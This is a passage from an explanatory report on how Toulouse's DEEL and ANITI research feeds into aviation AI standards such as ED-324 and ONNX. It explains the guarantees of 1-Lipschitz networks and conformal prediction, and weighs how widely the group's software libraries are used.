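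The committee could plausibly have used this work, but the evidence comes mainly from Toulouse. Pagetti lists input to WG-114/G-34 among the outcomes of the workgroup's practical studies but doesn't say what the input was. She and Gabreau both worked on the ACAS Xu study. ANITI also names Collins Aerospace as a partner in the verification work, and Cofer of Collins was one of the two speakers in a EUROCAE video about formal methods in ED-324. Collins is a large company, though, and Cofer may have had no part in the study. Better evidence may come from the committee's planned report on use cases for ED-324, which EUROCAE expects in June 2027. If the report includes ACAS Xu with a hybrid architecture, the connection will be much easier to establish.

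### Describing a network exactly

Pagetti's second chair is also involved in more technical standardisation work, on a file format called ONNX. Engineers usually train a network in one program and run it with another, and they often use ONNX to move it between them. If the format is ambiguous, for instance about how to treat pixels at the edge of an image, the two programs can get different results from the same file. The network on the aircraft would then differ slightly from the one the engineers verified.

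According to ANITI, some members of the chair are contributing to a "safety-related profile" of ONNX, after first working on another format, NNEF. They want a trained model to keep exactly the same meaning on its final hardware. Perotto and colleagues, who include Pagetti, set a similar goal for AIDGE, a French open-source platform for running AI on small devices. They want every model to have an unambiguous formal description, and engineers to be able to trace each layer of the network through to the source code.

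This could be useful because it addresses the last of the five steps in ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers cannot check whether the implemented model matches the trained one by looking at individual pieces of software or hardware. A precise file format would remove one possible cause of a mismatch. ANITI does not describe what its members have written for the profile, so we know only that they took part.

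### Cars, trains and the AI Act

According to Pagetti, the workgroup's practical studies also provided input to the automotive project on the "safety of the intended functionality", but she does not say what it was.

In rail, the workgroup studied how to recognise trackside signals with a camera. It proposed that developers write three documents for any dataset: a standard that defines the data, a specification of what the dataset must contain, and a protocol for checking it. A railway standard could adopt this approach fairly easily, but proposing a method in a research paper is not the same as helping to write a standard.

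The EU AI Act is relevant mainly because it requires EASA to write AI rules for aviation, and EASA hopes to rely on ED-324 for them. If it does, the work on ED-324 by Gabreau, Lefevre and Pagetti's chair could have more practical effect than EASA's citations of the white paper.

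## Who uses the software libraries, and what can they prove?

DEEL's libraries are free to download, but the public figures suggest that most have few users, and rarely show who those users are. Two of the methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these are narrow and don't prove that an aircraft system is safe.

### The tools and who maintains them

| Tool | What it does | Who is behind it |
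|---|---|---|
| Xplique | Estimates which parts of an input led to a network's answer | DEEL |
| PUNCC | Adds error margins to predictions (conformal prediction) | DEEL, with ANITI funding |
| deel-lip and deel-torchlip | Build and train 1-Lipschitz networks, in TensorFlow and PyTorch | DEEL |
| Orthogonium | Newer PyTorch building blocks for the same kind of network | DEEL |
| OODEEL | Flags images unlike those the network learned from | DEEL |
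| LARD | Runway images for training and testing, with a program that makes more | Airbus, Scalian, ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry |
| DECOMON | Proves properties of a trained network | Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus |

IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* page presents Xplique, PUNCC and deel-lip as DEEL's tools, while ANITI lists Xplique among the libraries it produced. Both descriptions are defensible because DEEL now belongs to ANITI's programme. PUNCC's own page, *Puncc*, credits ANITI's state funding and DEEL's support. *Orthogonium* (2026) describes DEEL as part of both IRT Saint Exupéry and the ANITI cluster.

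The last two tools in the table, LARD and DECOMON, have a looser connection to ANITI. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) lists no university or ANITI affiliation, but DEEL hosts the dataset and Claire Pagetti's ANITI chair contributes to it. DECOMON is linked to ANITI through Ducoffe, one of the three principal investigators of Pagetti's chair. It is unclear how many people use DECOMON outside Airbus and the chair.

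Xplique contains about 16 methods for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a network's answer. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch of an image at a time and records how far the network's score falls. If the score for "runway" falls most when the patch hides the runway, the network is probably relying on the runway to give its answer. Xplique can also test explanations, for example by deleting the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and checking that the score drops quickly. These methods could reveal that a network recognises runways by the grass beside them, but they prove nothing about images that nobody has examined.

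OODEEL scores how unfamiliar a new image is to a trained classifier. One of its methods flags an image if the classifier's highest score is low. This is a useful warning, but a classifier can also give a high score to an unfamiliar image, so OODEEL can't guarantee that it will detect one.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network guarantees

In many networks, a change too faint for a person to see can reverse the answer. Testing cannot rule this out, because there are too many possible changes to try. With deel-lip and deel-torchlip, engineers instead limit how fast the network's output can change:

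|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f gives the network's score, and the right-hand side is the distance between the inputs. Suppose the network answers "runway" when the score is positive and "no runway" when it is negative, and that an image scores 0.4. The score cannot change by more than the input does, so no disturbance smaller than 0.4 can bring the score down to zero and reverse the answer. Engineers can read this guarantee, known as a certificate, directly from the score.

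When there are more than two possible answers, the certificate depends on the gap between the two highest scores. For ordinary distance, the formula in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) divides this gap by √2, so a gap of 0.4 protects against disturbances of up to about 0.28.

These distances are smaller than they sound. Engineers calculate one by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1 and a disturbance spreads evenly over them, a distance of 0.4 changes each number by only 0.007, or about two of the 256 usual brightness levels. Fog or a low sun would change the picture much more, so the certificate would not cover them.

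Ordinary networks also have a limit on how fast their output can change, but calculating it exactly is impractical for large networks. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives an upper limit, but it is often too high to be useful. If each of ten layers could double a disturbance, the product would be 1,024, and a score of 0.4 would guarantee the answer only against disturbances smaller than about 0.0004. DEEL's libraries hold each layer's limit at 1 during training, so the product stays at 1 however many layers there are. They do this mainly with orthogonal matrices, which do not change the length of the vectors they multiply.

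### What it costs in accuracy

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argues that the 1-Lipschitz constraint does not by itself make a classifier less accurate. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions. The researchers also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to memorise random labels for a set of images with 99.96% accuracy, which shows how flexible such networks can be.

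But dividing the scores also shrinks them, so the network is no better protected than before. The real cost comes from asking for large certificates, which requires a different training objective. One that Béthune and colleagues discuss uses this penalty:

penalty = −y·f(x) + w·max(0, m − y·f(x))

The right answer y is +1 or −1, m is a margin that the engineers choose, and w is the weight of the second term. The first term rewards large scores on the correct side of zero, and so large certificates. The second penalises answers that are wrong or only narrowly right. When w is zero, training optimises only for large certificates, and Béthune and colleagues prove that on some data the classifier is then barely better than chance. A large w makes the network more accurate but gives it smaller certificates.

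In experiments with deel-lip, a small network with a well-tuned training objective reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without several techniques that usually help. The researchers call this competitive, but larger ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same images. The 88.2% also probably came with fairly small certificates, because the settings favoured accuracy.

Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently misses a runway in one image, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss it in every sufficiently similar image. Certificates address only the part of the white paper's robustness challenge that concerns treating similar inputs alike.

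### What conformal prediction guarantees

PUNCC works with any trained model, even one whose inner workings nobody understands. Engineers measure how large the model's errors usually are and widen its predictions to match.

Suppose a network draws a box around the runway, and engineers want the box to contain the whole runway at least 90% of the time. They would proceed as follows:

1. Collect n calibration images that the network did not learn from, with the true position of the runway marked on each.
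2. For each image, measure how many pixels the network's box would have to grow on every side to contain the runway.
3. Sort these numbers and take the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the acceptable error rate.
4. Enlarge every future box by that amount.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest number is 12 pixels, the system enlarges every box by 12 pixels on each side.

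This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case 12 pixels are enough.

The 90% is an average over all future images, so it can hide poor performance in rare conditions. If nine images in ten show clear weather and the boxes succeed in 95% of those, they need to succeed in only 45% of the foggy ones to reach 90% overall. DEEL's workgroup considered a guarantee for each individual image the ideal, but Pagetti notes that this requires knowing the distribution of inputs, and nobody knows that distribution for a camera on an aircraft.

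The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With any one set of 99 images, the true success rate would usually lie between about 84% and 95%. More calibration images would narrow this range.

Most importantly, the guarantee fails if new images differ systematically from the calibration images. Most of LARD's images are synthetic views generated from Google Earth, so a margin calculated from them would carry no guarantee for a real camera, although it might work well in practice. LARD also includes labelled footage from real landings, which would be a better basis if there were enough of it. *LARD 2.0* (2026) covers hundreds of major airports with several runways. It also defines the intended operating conditions more precisely, by concentrating on the approach and dividing it into zones. This makes it clearer where a guarantee should apply, but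 engineers would still have to show that the images resemble those from the aircraft's camera.

### From predictions to flight hours

A very low error rate needs a very large calibration set. The method needs k to be no larger than n, because there is no 101st smallest number in a list of 100. This gives:

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, so n ≥ 1/α − 1

The method needs at least nine images to produce a finite margin for an error rate of one in ten, and at least 999,999,999 for one in a billion. Collecting that many at one image per second would take almost 32 years. With fewer images, the method can guarantee only a box of unlimited size.

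Even that would not match aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because a camera system processing ten images per second makes 36,000 predictions an hour. If every miss counted as a catastrophic failure, α would have to be 36,000 times smaller than one in a billion, and engineers would need at least 36 trillion calibration images.

A single miss would rarely be catastrophic, though, because the system could combine several images or compare the camera's result with other instruments. But engineers could not simply multiply the error rates together. Consecutive images look alike, so a network that misses the runway in one will probably miss it in the next. Converting between errors per prediction and failures per hour, which is the white paper's challenge of probabilistic assessment, therefore requires a model of the whole system and of how its errors occur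 together.

Pagetti's slides propose combining statistical guarantees with the usual safety analysis. Engineers might, for instance, require an error rate of one in a thousand for the camera, which needs at least 999 calibration images, and rely on other equipment to catch what the camera misses. They would also have to show that the other equipment does not tend to fail in the same situations. Conformal prediction could supply one number in such an analysis if the flight conditions match the calibration data.

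### How many people use the libraries?

Download counts are the easiest figures to find, but they are hard to interpret because they include downloads by automated systems that reinstall a package each time they test a program, and because one download may serve a whole company. lesteve writes in *PyPI in the face* that Pepy, a site that tracks downloads of Python packages, shows higher counts than another counter.

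Xplique has the most downloads of the DEEL tools with recent counts. On 30 November 2026, Pepy's *xplique* page showed 202,952 downloads in total and 7,109 in the previous 30 days. However, 78% of the downloads in the previous quarter were of an old version, 1.3.1, released in November 2023. People who install a package by hand normally get the latest version, so most of these downloads probably came from a few automated systems set to install 1.3.1. Without that version, Xplique had about 1,600 downloads a month.

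The figures for deel-lip are much lower. Pepy's *deel-lip* page showed 45,956 total downloads on 25 November 2026, but only 325 in the previous 30 days. Seven older versions each had between 72 and 235 downloads in the quarter, which looks more like automated copying than people choosing a version. Some users may have moved to deel-torchlip or Orthogonium, since many researchers now prefer PyTorch to TensorFlow. OODEEL is also small. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *Oodeel* page recorded 56 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub and two forks (copies for further development).

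The best comparison is between PUNCC and MAPIE, another free library for conformal prediction. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "conformal-prediction" keyword* list and Ecosyste.ms' *mapie* page give figures for both from spring 2024, and more recent star counts are also available:

| Measure | PUNCC | MAPIE |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in a month, spring 2024 | 357 | 50,766 |
| GitHub stars, spring 2024 | 242 | 1,068 |
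| GitHub stars, 2026 | 403 (August) | 1,530 (April) |

MAPIE had about 140 times as many downloads as PUNCC but about four times as many stars. Automated installations probably inflate the download ratio, so the real difference in users may well lie between the two. MAPIE's 2026 star count comes from SourcePulse's *MAPIE by scikit-learn-contrib* page, which suggests that PUNCC has grown slightly faster since 2024, from a much lower base.

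MAPIE is also largely French. According to Ecosyste.ms, its developers include Capgemini Invent, Quantmetry, Michelin and the university ENS Paris-Saclay. A lack of French industrial interest in the method is therefore unlikely to explain PUNCC's lower numbers. A library also does not seem to need a large institution behind it to be popular. Pepy lists a single author, Henrik Boström, for *crepes*, another conformal library, which had 20,682 downloads in 30 days. But Pepy shows only 783 downloads for *torchcp*, a rival library aimed at deep learning.

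Xplique also faces strong competition. SoftwareMill's *A complete guide on computer vision XAI libraries*, an undated post by a software consultancy, ranks nine popular explanation libraries by GitHub stars. Captum, a PyTorch library, is second and Xplique is eighth. Xplique's inclusion does show that people outside the partnership noticed it. DEEL designed it mainly for TensorFlow, which is probably one handicap. According to the developers' description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Xplique* page, it supports PyTorch only partially and some methods may fail with newer versions of TensorFlow.

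### Partners, outsiders and certified products

Other software that relies on a library would be a better sign of adoption than downloads. In September 2025, the Libraries.io entry for *Xplique* listed two packages that depended on it and no code repositories. MAPIE had nine dependent packages and five dependent repositories in spring 2024. These counts miss private software, where an aircraft manufacturer would be most likely to use such a tool.

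DEEL's partners may therefore use the libraries much more than the public figures suggest. Paul Novello created OODEEL partly so that DEEL's industrial partners would adopt its methods, according to the library's page, *Oodeel*. DEEL also puts researchers and engineers from the partner companies in the same place, so the companies can get help directly. IRT Saint Exupéry's count of deliveries does not show whether a partner used a library in product development or only tried it.

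Research on 1-Lipschitz networks extends well beyond Toulouse. A tutorial by Brau and colleagues at the University of Cagliari describes ten years of it. This research is evidence of interest in the method, which DEEL did not invent, but it does not show that outsiders use deel-lip.

EASA's own research offers little evidence about the libraries. Its MLEAP project tested academic methods and industrial tools for checking whether datasets are complete and representative, but the summary of these tests in *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, does not name the tools. They found that no single tool was enough and that experts still had to interpret the results carefully. The same probably applies to DEEL's libraries, since each addresses only one part of the problem.

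It is unclear whether EASA had certified any machine-learning function for an aircraft by December 2026. ED-324 was still a draft, so a manufacturer would probably have had to agree with EASA on much of the required evidence case by case. The download figures and research papers do not show that any approved product uses a DEEL library, but such use could go unreported because manufacturers rarely publish their certification evidence.
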